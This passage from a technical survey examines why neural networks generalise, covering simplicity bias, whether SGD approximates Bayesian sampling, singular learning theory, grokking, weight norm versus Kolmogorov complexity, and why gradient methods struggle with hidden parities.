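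The measure is also inaccurate for complicated functions. Listing a function's 128 answers takes 128 bits, but Lempel–Ziv scores for random functions reach 179. The exact slope of the prior against K is therefore less reliable than the contrast between σ = 1 and σ = 8, which also appears when the researchers measure complexity by the share of yes answers or by the length of a logical formula.

### Other architectures

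Not every neural network has this preference, since the same ten layers of tanh units can have it or largely lose it depending on the size of their weights. Mingard and colleagues consider σ = 8 artificial, and people don't normally train networks with such settings. Still, "neural networks favour simple functions" is shorthand for a claim about particular units, depths and weight distributions.

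A function's *sensitivity* measures how often changing one input changes its answer. According to the 2023 version of Mingard and colleagues' study, Bhattamishra and colleagues found that random transformers also tend to compute functions with low sensitivity, and that sensitivity agrees well with other measures of complexity. This is consistent with Goldblum and colleagues' finding that untrained GPT-2 networks produced simple binary sequences more often than complex ones. Neither finding shows whether the preference in a large transformer is strong enough to cancel the growth in the number of complicated functions, and the tanh networks show that a weaker preference can fail to do so.

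## What does training add to that preference?

The prior over functions comes from random weights. Training starts at one random point and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, so it could favour quite different functions from those found by drawing random weights until some fit the data. According to the *volume hypothesis*, good solutions fill far more of weight space than bad ones that fit equally well, so almost any method of finding a fit will find a good one. The rival hypothesis is that gradient descent has a preference of its own, without which networks would generalise much worse.

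Some networks fit the training data but fail on test data. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss landscapes are all you need*, used SGD to fit 11 training points with a "poisoned" loss that also made the network fail on five test points. Ordinary training almost never produces such a network, and the two hypotheses disagree about why.

### A million training runs

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, trained the same network a million times and counted how often it arrived at each function. The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units and learned to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. It trained on 10,000 images, and two runs counted as the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 test images, so about 10³⁰ functions fit the training set. Each run started from new random weights and stopped after the first epoch with no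 training errors. For comparison, the researchers drew a million functions from the posterior, using the Gaussian process approximation.

The two sets of functions were very similar. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability in both. The 913 functions found in both samples made up 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the posterior draws. Their probabilities in the two samples usually agreed to within a factor of ten, although the average function that fits has a posterior probability of only 10⁻³⁰. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. Agreement was similar for pictures of clothing, film reviews and radar data, and for several variants of SGD.

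These numbers make the match look a little more remarkable than it is. Mingard and colleagues also found that some test images are much harder than others, and that errors on different images are nearly independent, so multiplying 100 error rates, one per image, predicts a function's probability fairly well. Two learners that have trouble with the same images will therefore give similar probabilities to most of the common functions.

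The agreement also depends on the data. With random labels on 20% of the training images, the functions found by both methods still made up 99.3% of the posterior draws but only 24.3% of the training runs. Gradient descent made the result worse in this case, since trained networks had an average error of 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the posterior.

Mingard and colleagues suggest an explanation for both results. If one function fills vastly more of weight space than the others, training from a random starting point will probably reach it, whatever the details of the path. Random labels shrink these differences in volume, so the details matter more. The details can also matter with correct labels. With a different loss and Adam, a variant of SGD, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Making the steps four times larger then reduced it to 2.14%. Such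 differences mainly concern the second-order question of how to improve a network that already generalises.

### Guessing the weights

The Gaussian process models infinitely wide networks, so the comparison doesn't directly test finite ones. Chiang and colleagues tested finite networks with a method they call *guess and check*, which draws every weight at random between −1 and 1 and repeats this until the network labels all the training images correctly. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, to separate two classes of handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 photographs. The network was large enough that some settings of its weights would fit the training images but misclassify 10,000 test images.

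The training sets had only 2 to 32 images, because guessing quickly becomes impractical as the number of images grows. Coin tosses would get all 32 labels right about once in four billion attempts. A network with a suitable prior needs fewer attempts, but still far too many for thousands of images.

The guessed networks did about as well as SGD-trained networks with similar losses, and much better than linear models. The losses were calculated after rescaling the weights in each layer to a standard size. By this measure, most guessed networks have a high loss, even though they make no training errors. Chiang and colleagues say that SGD would do much better than guessing if they compared all the networks regardless of loss, so their result doesn't show that guessing works as well as training.

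They also tried larger training sets with methods that search for better weights without calculating gradients, including one that changes a single weight at a time. The networks again generalised about as well as those trained with SGD, though the researchers accept that this doesn't directly support the volume hypothesis. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* trained an image classifier with 11 gradient methods and two that don't use gradients, and all 13 versions did far better than a linear model. Gradients are not essential for good generalisation, but a step-by-step search could still have a preference that random draws lack.

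The architecture, however, seems essential. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that the guess-and-check result still holds with a different loss function, but not with an architecture designed to have no preference among functions.

### A better starting point for SGD

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and found that Chiang and colleagues had put SGD at a disadvantage by using starting weights between −1 and 1. These weights are unusually large for LeNet, so its outputs are large too. As soon as the network labels every training image correctly, the loss is close to zero and the gradients almost vanish. Training then stalls while some images are still very close to the boundary between the classes.

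With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD from these large weights averaged 83.6% test accuracy, compared with 82.8% for guessing. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Guessing didn't improve, because rescaling a layer of this ReLU network doesn't change its classifications. When Peleg and Hein started from guessed networks that already fit the data, SGD improved almost all of them.

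Training adds a lot here, cutting the error from about 17% to 4%. But guessing, which needs no gradients, had already cut it from 50%, the error rate of a coin toss, to 17% using only 16 images.

Peleg and Hein then varied the network's width and depth. Wider networks generalised better when trained by SGD, but guessing gave about the same accuracy at every width, and random weights were about as likely to fit the data. They attribute the benefit of width to SGD, which found boundaries further from the training images in wider networks. Deeper networks did worse with guessing and either worse or no better with SGD, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, since their training sets were tiny.

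### When guessing provably fails

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that guessing can be much worse than gradient descent. The task is to reconstruct a table of numbers from a few weighted sums of its entries. The true table has low *rank*, which means it can be built by adding a few patterns, each made by multiplying a column of numbers by a row. The learner represents its answer as a product of several large tables of weights, a simple kind of neural network that theorists often use as a test case.

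As the width increases, guess and check becomes no better than drawing one set of random weights and ignoring the data. In a network without nonlinear units, this happens because each entry of the answer is a sum over many independent paths, so at large widths the entries behave like independent normal random numbers. Learning some sums of these entries gives no information about the other directions. The uniform prior has the same problem, but this prior comes from an ordinary-looking network. Earlier work proved that gradient descent from small starting weights does find low-rank answers in this setting.

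Increasing the depth has the opposite effect. A single pattern tends to dominate the product of many random matrices, so the prior favours low rank. For networks without nonlinear units and with suitably rescaled weights, Alexander and colleagues prove that guessing becomes perfect as depth increases. In Peleg and Hein's image experiments, guessing got worse with depth, so neither result gives a general rule.

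The theorem about width covers units such as tanh, whose output changes sign when the input does, but not ReLU. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves a more favourable result for ReLU networks by extending the earlier argument that a narrow network has many wide copies. The earlier argument fixed some weights at exact values, but weights that can take any value in a range have probability zero of landing on those values. Madhow and Wang instead let every weight vary slightly and show that there is enough room to do so without spoiling the function.

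Suppose a network of width w and depth d explains the data, and we draw a network of width W and depth D uniformly from those that fit n examples. Apart from constants and logarithms, its error is at most about

wdWD / n.

A VC bound would have roughly W²D² in place of wdWD. For a large network with 10 layers of 1,000 units and a small one with two layers of 10 units, the new bound requires about 500 times fewer examples. But it still grows with W, so if we keep the data fixed and keep widening the network, as Alexander and colleagues do, the bound eventually becomes vacuous. The two theorems therefore don't conflict.

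Madhow and Wang also allow some wrong labels. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, their bound on the error is of order Wε, where W is the width. This is above 100% for a width of 1,000 and 1% wrong labels. Mingard and colleagues' posterior had a far lower error than this with 20% random labels, so the bound is probably very loose in that case.

### Cold posteriors

Other evidence comes from methods that sample weights from a posterior instead of searching for one good setting. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, gave each weight setting a probability proportional to exp(−U/T), where U is the total training loss minus the logarithm of the prior and T is a *temperature*. Setting T = 1 gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior. They drew many weight settings by adding controlled noise to gradient steps, then averaged the predictions.

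At T = 1, the average predicted worse than a single network trained by SGD, both for a 20-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 and for a network that classified film reviews. Lowering the temperature helped. The image classifier improved markedly below T = 0.1, and even at T = 0.0001 the average did better than SGD. A temperature of 0.1 amounts to counting every training example ten times and sharpening the prior to match, which Bayes' rule doesn't justify. Wenzel and colleagues' checks suggested that the sampler was accurate, so faulty sampling probably doesn't explain the effect. On artificial data drawn from the prior, T = 1 worked best, as expected.

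One reply is that the cold posterior effect comes from ordinary flaws in the model. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced it with carefully selected data, randomly altered copies of the images, or a poor prior, each of which was enough on its own. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) shows that a cold posterior helps only if the ordinary one underfits.

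Mingard and colleagues' posterior contains only functions that fit the training set perfectly, whereas Wenzel and colleagues' posterior at T = 1 also includes weights that underfit it, if there are enough of them. The two studies therefore tested different posteriors, and a poor result for one doesn't refute the other. Anyone who calls SGD "approximately Bayesian" needs to specify the prior, likelihood and temperature.

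*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that if the noise in SGD had the same strength everywhere and in every direction, SGD would sample from a posterior whose temperature depended on the noise. It would visit each low-loss region in proportion to the region's total posterior probability. Real SGD noise isn't uniform in this way, but the idealised case raises the question of what gives a region a high probability.

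### How much room a solution has

Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* answers that question for large datasets. If a solution has an average loss of L nats per example, a nearby weight setting with an average loss of L + ε has a total loss nε higher on n examples, so its posterior probability is lower by a factor of exp(−nε). Only settings with ε below about 1/n contribute much to the probability of the region around the solution. That probability is therefore roughly exp(−nL) times the prior volume of those settings.

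How fast this volume shrinks depends on the shape of the loss:

- If the loss rises like w² as one weight w moves away from the solution, w can vary by about √ε. The volume shrinks like ε to the power 1/2.
- If the loss rises like w⁴, the volume shrinks like ε to the power 1/4.
- If the weight has no effect, the volume doesn't shrink at all.
- If two weights a and b matter only through their product, and the loss is (ab)², the volume shrinks like ε to the power 1/2, apart from a logarithm. Together they cost about as much as one ordinary weight.

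The power is called λ, the *learning coefficient*. With ε = 1/n, the volume is about n to the power −λ. Taking minus the logarithm of the region's probability gives its Bayesian cost:

cost ≈ nL + λ ln n,

where the omitted terms grow more slowly. In a model with d weights that all behave like the first example, λ is d/2. Networks have many weights that are redundant or act only in combination, so their λ can be far lower. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts this strongly: "overparametrized" models aren't really overparametrised. It adds that generalisation isn't just a matter of broad basins. A broad but ordinary basin, where the loss is 0.01w² instead of w², has ten times the volume but the same λ. Its advantage stays fixed as n grows, while a lower λ gains more and more.

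Suppose that solution A is simple but slightly inaccurate, with L = 0.12 and λ = 20, and that solution B has L = 0.10 and λ = 100. Their costs in nats are:

| Examples, n | Cost of A | Cost of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 258 | 791 |
| 10,000 | 1,384 | 1,921 |
| 42,600 | 5,325 | 5,326 |
| 100,000 | 12,230 | 11,151 |

The posterior prefers A up to about 42,600 examples and B beyond that. The switch is abrupt because probability falls exponentially with the combined penalty for error and complexity. At 10,000 examples the posterior favours A by a factor of e⁵³⁷, and at 100,000 it favours B by a factor of e¹⁰⁷⁹.

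MDL produced the same kind of switch between a 50-bit model and a 400-bit one, and λ ln n is also a description length. Specifying weights in a region of volume n to the power −λ takes λ log₂ n bits, or λ ln n nats. An ordinary weight needs ½ log₂ n bits, or about 6.6 bits for 10,000 examples. More data justify specifying the weights more precisely, so the model's description grows with n, whereas the two MDL models had fixed lengths. These bits are relative to the prior over the network's weights, not to a universal machine, so λ needn't vary with K.

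Nobody can work out λ by hand for a large network, but we can estimate it by sampling. If we draw weights from the posterior near a solution, the total loss exceeds its minimum by about λ nats on average. So we can run noisy gradient steps around a trained network and record how far the loss rises. The estimate's accuracy depends on the sampling, which is difficult in a space with millions of dimensions.

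Peleg and Hein's experiments, which guess weights at random, give a cruder measurement. Minus the logarithm of the probability that random weights fit the data is the Bayesian code length if we treat every fit as perfect. This length rose with depth but not with width, so the extra weights in wider networks added almost nothing to it, as the theory allows. But λ describes behavior at large n, so we can't estimate it from these experiments, which used at most a few dozen images.

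### Grokking

In *grokking*, a network memorises its training set and then, much later in training, begins to generalise. The usual tasks are simple arithmetic, such as an operation on two numbers modulo 97. The full table has 9,409 answers, and listing the half used for training takes about 31,000 bits, while the rule can be written as a very short program. A network can fit the training half perfectly either by memorising it or by learning the rule.

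Grokking is a good test of the claim that training samples from the posterior. If the posterior strongly favours the rule, a learner that sampled from it directly would generalise as soon as it fit the data. The network instead memorises first, so how quickly training reaches a solution matters as well as the solution's volume. Training eventually leaves the memorised solution, which fits the volume account better. If the rule has a lower λ, singular learning theory can explain why the network ends up with it, but the theory doesn't predict how long the change takes. In the example of A and B, the preference changed because n grew, whereas in grokking n stays the same and only training time increases.

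*Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) estimated the complexity of a network's weights during this change, as the network learned arithmetic modulo 97. The network stopped making training errors within a few epochs, but its loss on held-out examples reached zero only after about 1,000. The estimated complexity stayed high while the held-out loss was high, fell when that loss reached zero, and kept falling afterwards. In a network trained on pictures of clothing, the estimate rose when the network started to overfit.

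To make their estimate, they round each weight to one of 256 levels, which takes eight binary digits, and collect the leading digits of all the weights into one array, the second digits into another, and so on. They cut each array into blocks of four by four digits and look up a value for each distinct block in a table. Other researchers made the table by running a huge number of very small programs and counting how often each block came out, since by Levin's coding theorem a frequent output has a short description. They add up the values of the distinct blocks, plus the logarithm of the number of times each one occurs, and divide the total by the result for random weights, so 100% means no detectable structure.

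The table has only 65,536 possible blocks, which limits what the method can detect in a large network. An array of 13.7 million random digits, one for each weight in the largest clothing network, contains about 856,000 blocks, so on average fewer than one of the possible blocks is missing. For arrays this large, the estimate mostly reflects which blocks are absent and how unevenly the others occur. A pattern that spans many blocks, like the digits of π, would look random. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues acknowledge this saturation and show that their method saturates less than earlier ones. They also note that the estimate is too high if digits in different arrays are related, which they may be.

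The size of the effect is unclear. In the text, the complexity of the largest clothing network after training is about 5% of its starting value, but a results table lists 95.5% for a trained network, a fall of less than 5%. In five large image classifiers, most of the structure was in the leading digits of the weights, and the last digits looked random. The result also depends heavily on how complexity is estimated. Gzip compression and an older method that keeps only one digit per weight showed no meaningful relation to learning in the clothing networks.

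A more basic problem is that the method measures the complexity of a network's weights rather than of the function they compute. It gives an untrained network a complexity of 100%, although untrained networks usually compute simple functions. So a fall in measured complexity during training doesn't by itself show that the function is getting simpler, because the untrained network may have computed a simpler function than the trained one does. In grokking, the fall coincides with the move from a memorised table to a rule, which suggests that the function does get simpler there. To show this, one would have to find the shortest description that reproduces the network's answers at each stage of training.

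## Do small weights amount to short programs?

Weight decay penalises large weights, but it is not obvious that this also penalises complicated functions. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) proves that the two are closely related for one kind of network, in which functions with lower Kolmogorov complexity can be computed with smaller weights. The proof requires a network that can run any program, which most networks can't do.

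### Which networks can run which programs

A *logic circuit* passes zeros and ones through a fixed arrangement of gates such as AND and NOT. A ReLU unit can act as a gate. For example, if a and b are each 0 or 1, a unit that outputs a + b − 1 when this is positive, and 0 otherwise, computes "a AND b". Conversely, the chips that run a network consist of gates. An ordinary *feedforward* network, in which data pass through each layer once, therefore has the same computational power as a circuit. Its input length and number of steps are fixed in advance.

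A program can take inputs of any length and run for any number of steps, but a circuit, such as a feedforward network, has a fixed limit on both. For example, the school method for adding two numbers works for numbers of any length, but a circuit built for 100-digit numbers can't add 101-digit ones. *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2024) cites a theorem that a computation of T steps fits into a feedforward network with a depth of order T and a size of order T². So a short program that runs for a long time may need an enormous network.

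A looped network avoids this by applying the same layers as many times as the computation needs. It also needs a memory that can grow, because a machine with a fixed number of possible states must eventually stop or repeat itself. A transformer can use its *context*, the list of positions it reads from, as this memory. A language model that writes out intermediate steps and reads them back also loops, since each new token passes through the same weights and lengthens the context. Musat cites proofs that both designs can have the full power of a universal machine. Real models have this power only up to the limits of their context and running time.

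### Where the logarithm comes from

Musat's networks are looped transformers whose weights are whole multiples of a fixed step δ, up to some maximum size. (A weight with unlimited digits could hold unlimited information.) Let N(f) be the smallest possible value of

the sum over all weights θᵢ of |θᵢ/δ|ᵖ

among networks that compute f. With p = 2 this is the sum of squares that weight decay penalises, measured in units of δ². Musat proves that for any p of at least 1,

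N(f) ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

in the sense that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as K(f) grows. For a function with a million-bit shortest program, the right-hand side is about 50,000.

One half of the proof turns a network into a program. Suppose the network has n non-zero weights. A unit with no non-zero incoming weights always outputs zero, so we can delete it. That leaves at most about n units, so each weight matrix has at most about n rows and columns. We can then list the non-zero weights row by row, using log₂ n bits for each one's column. The values take a few more bits each when most weights are small, and a fixed program can simulate the network from the list. A thousand non-zero weights of the smallest size therefore need about 10,000 bits for their positions, plus a smaller amount for the rest. Every non-zero weight adds at least 1 to the sum, so a network with a small sum always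 has a short description.

The other half stores a program in a network. Musat encodes the program's bits in which entries of a square matrix are 0 and which are δ. Choosing which 1,000 entries of a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix are non-zero can record about 11,400 bits, or 11 per non-zero weight. To read the matrix, the network keeps one pointer to the current column and another to the current row. The column pointer advances at each loop, and the row pointer advances only when the column pointer returns from the last column to the first. The column pointer selects a column, and a threshold blocks every unit except the one for the current row. For a matrix with b rows, this takes about 11b extra weights. The network then copies the program into its context, and a fixed set of weights runs it by simulating a universal machine.

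The logarithm comes from the positions of the non-zero weights. Specifying each position takes about log₂ n bits, and the choice of position can store about that many bits.

The ratio approaches 1 very slowly. With the matrix size in Musat's proof, storing a million bits takes about 375,000 non-zero weights, rather than the 50,000 that a ratio of 1 would give. The two figures come within a factor of two only at around 10 trillion bits, about 70 times the size of LLaMA2-70B at 2 bits per weight. A better choice of matrix needs fewer weights, but the theorem gives no guarantee at any particular size.

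### What follows for weight decay

MDL minimises the bits for the model plus the bits for the data given the model. Weight decay instead adds a multiple of the squared weights to the training loss. Musat shows that the two objectives nearly agree if the multiple is right. We write C for the length of the shortest two-part description. If we add log₂ C bits for each unit of N(f), the ratio of the best weight-decay solution's description length to C tends to 1. When C is a million bits, we add about 20 bits per unit.

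In practice nobody knows C, so one would have to find the right amount of weight decay by trial and error. The guarantee is also weaker than the usual one for universal codes, which allows only a constant number of extra bits. At a length of a million bits, a ratio of 1.01 allows 10,000 extra bits.

This theorem covers only looped networks, and only the best possible weights for each function, so it doesn't by itself explain why stronger weight decay stopped Kim and colleagues' larger language models from overfitting. Zhang and Louis found that a trained network's weights can be far larger than its function requires, so large weights don't show that a function is complicated, even though small weights do show that it is simple.

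The fixed step also matters because a weight can add a lot to the sum of squares even when its value takes only a few bits to write down. If δ is 1/256, a weight of 1 adds as much as 65,536 weights of size δ. The networks in Musat's proof avoid this problem by storing the program entirely in weights of size δ, but we have no reason to expect training to produce such networks.

### Counting gates

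*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) proves a related result for *ResNets*, which are networks without loops in which each layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. The result measures complexity by the number of gates in a circuit.

We multiply the size of each weight by how strongly the network's output responds to it, and add up the results to get a total, R. If we delete connections at random and enlarge the remaining ones to compensate, the output stays the same on average and the errors partly cancel. About R²/ε² connections are enough to keep the typical error below ε. With R = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 connections, however many the network started with. This argument is heuristic, and the rigorous proof uses a stricter version of R.

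No known algorithm for finding the smallest circuit that fits some data does much better than trying every circuit. But suppose that approximating a function to within ε takes about ε to the power −γ gates, so that harder functions have a larger γ. Jacot found that if γ is above 2, an average of many such functions is as easy to approximate as the functions themselves, up to a constant factor, because one can sample from the functions and combine many small, rough circuits with a few large, accurate ones. The set of functions below a given complexity is then nearly *convex*, meaning that averages of its members stay close to it. Convexity often lets gradient methods find the best solution without getting stuck. Jacot infers a γ of about 18 for language models from how slowly they improve with more data, although the formula behind this figure is for squared error, which is not the loss those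 models use.

Minimising the ResNet measure doesn't recover the smallest circuit exactly. Translating a circuit into a ResNet and back can square the number of gates, ignoring smaller factors, so if 1,000 gates are enough, the resulting circuit is only guaranteed to have at most about a million. Jacot suspects that the increase is this large only for functions whose intermediate steps are very irregular. The measure also penalises abrupt changes, so a sharp step from 0 to 1 has an infinite ResNet norm even though a tiny circuit can compute it.

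There is also no proof yet that gradient descent reaches the minimum. The simpler version of R has the convexity needed for such a proof, but Jacot's theorem relating the ResNet measure to circuit size uses the stricter version, which is harder to optimise.

### The shortest network that fits

Counting gates also penalises programs that are short but slow. A few lines of code can test whether a number is prime by trying every pair of possible factors, but a circuit needs separate gates for every step. Chatterjee and Sudijono deal with this by describing the network in a notation that includes instructions like "repeat this block k times".

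They define a small programming language with whole-number variables, addition, comparisons, if-statements and loops, and translate each statement into layers of ReLU units. To check whether a whole number x is zero, for example, the network computes

ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x − 1) − 2 ReLU(x),

which is 1 when x is 0 and 0 for every other whole number. For a loop, the network contains B + 1 copies of the loop's body, where B is the largest value that any variable can take, and a switch stops the unneeded copies from changing anything. The prime test has three loops inside one another. For numbers up to 1,000, B is a million, so the network contains about 10¹⁸ copies of the innermost step. Its description remains short because each loop needs only one repeat instruction.

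Chatterjee and Sudijono then consider a learner that returns the network with the shortest description that fits all the training data. If the labels come from a program with L statements and V variables, the learner reaches an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, given

n = (c L³V² ln B + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples, for some constant c. (Here δ is again the probability of failure.) The proof is close to that of the Occam bound. The network that encodes the true program fits the data, so the learner's network can't have a longer description. There are only finitely many networks with descriptions that short, and any two that disagree on a share ε of inputs are unlikely to agree on every example. The learner's network therefore probably agrees with the true program on nearly all inputs, though it needn't work in the same way.

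For the prime test, L is 11, V is 9 and B is N² for numbers up to N. If we take c = 1 for illustration, an error of 1% requires about 300 million examples when N is a million, far more than there are numbers to learn. When N is a trillion, it requires about 600 million, or 0.06% of the numbers. Always answering "not prime" in that range would give an error of just under 4%. The formula is therefore useful only for very large ranges. Chatterjee and Sudijono expect that they could tighten the dependence on L and V.

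The theorem doesn't carry over to weight decay on an ordinary feedforward network. Weight decay penalizes every copy of a repeated layer, whereas a description with a repeat instruction includes the layer only once. In a looped network, all the repetitions share the same weights, so weight decay penalizes them only once. Shaw and colleagues found the same thing when they calculated how many bits different codes need for a transformer that runs a given program. With weights shared between layers and suitable rounding, the number of bits stayed close to the program's length. Without either, their limit on the number of bits grew with the number of layers, and so with the program's running time.

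### When training misses the short solution

None of these theorems gives a way to find the best network. Training might fail because the wrong network scores best on the objective, or because the right network scores best but training doesn't find it. Shaw and colleagues distinguished between these two reasons in an experiment where training missed a simple solution they had built by hand.

The task was to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Shaw and colleagues measured description length by the KL distance between a distribution over the weights and an adjustable prior, so weights that cluster around a few values take fewer bits to describe. The hand-built transformer took about 870 bits to describe and made no mistakes, even on strings of lengths not in the training set. When they trained the network on the same objective from random weights, it also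 fitted the training set perfectly, but it took about 2.8 million bits and classified only 60% of the strings of unfamiliar lengths correctly. Ordinary training got 56% of them right, and guessing would get about half.

The objective therefore favoured the right network, whose description was shorter by a factor of more than 3,000, but the optimiser failed to find it. In a smaller test, on a network that only had to copy its input, Shaw and colleagues identified a possible cause. The solution with the short description has weights in several tight clusters, but training from random weights merged the clusters into one broad group, which takes many more bits to describe. They suggest looking for training methods that prevent this.

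### From the best weights to a prior over weights

The simplest network could still matter if training behaved like sampling from a Bayesian posterior with a prior over weights that favoured short programs. Musat did a preliminary analysis of this for looped transformers and got mostly negative results. Suppose we draw every weight independently from the same distribution and let the network grow without limit. If the expected number of non-zero weights stays finite, they are so sparse that they almost never form a working program, and nearly all the networks output nothing. If the expected number grows without limit, the chance of drawing a network with a small norm falls to zero.

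The second case doesn't rule out a preference for simple functions, because a network with many large weights can still compute a simple function. The untrained networks in Valle Pérez and colleagues' experiments often did. Musat leaves open whether something similar happens in looped networks.

Defining a prior directly from the norm instead, with a probability proportional to β^(−N(f)) for some fixed number β, does not work. There are roughly 2ᴷ functions of complexity K, but N(f) is only about K/log₂ K. Because of the logarithm, the β needed to offset the number of functions grows with K, from about 1,000 at a complexity of 1,000 bits to about a million at a million bits. For any fixed β, the complicated functions eventually outweigh the simple ones, and the total probability is infinite. The tanh networks with large weights had a less extreme version of this problem, since their preference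 for simple functions was too weak to offset the number of complicated ones.

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, approaches the question from singular learning theory, which relates a solution's probability to the volume of weights around it. That theory assumes that inputs are drawn independently from one distribution, so it is hard to apply when a network receives a different kind of input after training. Bushnaq bounds the prediction error of Bayesian learning on neural networks without this assumption. The argument starts from a uniform prior over programs of limited length. If one of these programs generated the data, the usual error bound for Solomonoff induction applies, whatever the order or source of the inputs.

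A limit on total error doesn't determine when the errors occur. If a learner has seen only daytime photographs and the correct rule treats night-time ones differently, it may make many of its mistakes when night-time photographs first appear. The bound limits its total mistakes as long as it keeps learning from the correct answers, but a network whose weights stay fixed after training gets no such corrections.

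In an earlier sketch, *Proof idea SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq hoped to show something stronger, that Bayesian learning on transformers or other looping networks, with a roughly uniform prior over weights, is equivalent to Solomonoff induction over programs with limited computing resources. Bushnaq has since added a note that the sketch contains many mistakes and that the later post replaces it. Musat's negative results don't refute the later post's argument, because they concern networks that grow without limit, whereas Bushnaq limits the length of the programs.

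A more serious objection, raised by a contributor to the discussion *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction*, is that updating a prior on the data is typically a completely different algorithm from gradient descent, which searches only near its current weights. Mingard and colleagues' million training runs are evidence that the two can still give similar results on an easy image task. But on Shaw and colleagues' odd-or-even task, local search never found a much shorter solution, even though the objective strongly favoured it.

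## Why are some short rules hard for networks to learn?

Low Kolmogorov complexity doesn't guarantee that a network can learn a rule. Take inputs of d bits, choose a secret subset of the positions, and label each input by whether that subset contains an odd number of ones. This rule is a *parity*. A few lines of code describe it, plus d bits to mark the subset, yet gradient training struggles with it when d is large. A cryptographic random-number generator also has a short program, and there training should fail altogether, because nobody knows a feasible way to predict the output. (Shaw and colleagues' odd-or-even task was the parity of all the bits, with no hidden subset.)

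Lack of data is not the obstacle. A set of 30 bits has 2³⁰, or about a billion, subsets, so the formula for a finite class requires only about 2,400 examples for an error of 1% with 95% confidence.

The right algorithm can also find the subset quickly. Suppose there are three bits, and let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be 1 for positions in the subset and 0 for the rest. If 110 and 011 have odd labels and 111 has an even one, then, modulo 2,

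s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1 and s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0.

The first and third equations give s₃ = 1, so s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1. This is *Gaussian elimination*, the usual method for solving linear equations. With 30 bits, 40 random examples are enough to determine all of them about 99.9% of the time.

In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained ReLU networks on random parities of d bits. Each network had one hidden layer of 10d units, which is enough to express every such parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than chance after a reasonable training time.

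### The gradient is nearly the same for every parity

Write the label as χ(x), equal to +1 for even and −1 for odd. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so the average of their product is zero. Let p(x) be the network's output and g(x) the derivative of that output with respect to one weight. With a squared loss of ½(p − χ)², the gradient for that weight is

E[p g] − E[χ g],

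where E is the average over all inputs. Only E[χ g] depends on the target. Because the 2ᵈ parities are uncorrelated with one another, the squares of E[χ g] for all of them add up to E[g²], so the average square is E[g²]/2ᵈ. Adding up the weights gives Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' bound:

variance of the gradient across targets ≤ G²/2ᵈ,

where G² is the average squared length of the output's gradient.

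With 30 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the subset therefore has a typical size of at most about G/33,000. Estimating the gradient from a batch of B examples adds random error of about G/√B, so detecting this part would need a batch of about a billion examples. A deeper or wider network doesn't help unless it increases G enormously.

The argument builds on Kearns's *statistical-query* model, in which a learner asks for the average of some quantity over the data and gets an answer within a stated tolerance, without seeing individual examples. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains that most known PAC algorithms have statistical-query versions, which also tolerate randomly flipped labels, but Kearns proved that no efficient statistical-query algorithm learns parities. Gaussian elimination can learn them efficiently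 because it combines individual examples, but it fails when some labels are wrong. Researchers generally believe that no fast algorithm can learn parities from such data.

This doesn't prove that gradient descent can never learn a hidden parity. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) points out that the standard impossibility theorem lets an adversary choose the small errors in the gradient. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) notes that real SGD has no such adversary, and that a sufficiently contrived network with suitable starting weights can carry out Gaussian elimination while SGD trains it. The variance argument also averages over many possible targets, so it doesn't apply to one fixed target such as the parity of all the bits, although in practice that parity is no easier for gradient methods.

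### Small subsets and intermediate steps

If the subset is known to contain only three of the 30 positions, there are 4,060 candidates instead of a billion, and the same bound allows a signal of about G/64. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) tested subsets of two to four positions out of 10, 20 or 30. All fifteen main network designs learned these parities within 100,000 steps from at least five of 25 random starts, for at least one step size.

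For a subset of k positions out of n, the number of training steps grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k. Specifying the subset takes about k log₂ n bits, and determining it takes about that many examples. Since n^k = 2^(k log₂ n), training time grew roughly exponentially with the length of the description. The time needed to try every short program also grows exponentially with program length.

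SGD wasn't guessing at random, however. If it had been, some runs would have succeeded unusually early by luck, and none of a million did. The error usually stayed near chance for a long time and then fell suddenly, but Barak and colleagues show that the gradient is slightly different at the relevant positions, and that training amplifies this difference long before the error falls. They also saw grokking when the training set was small.

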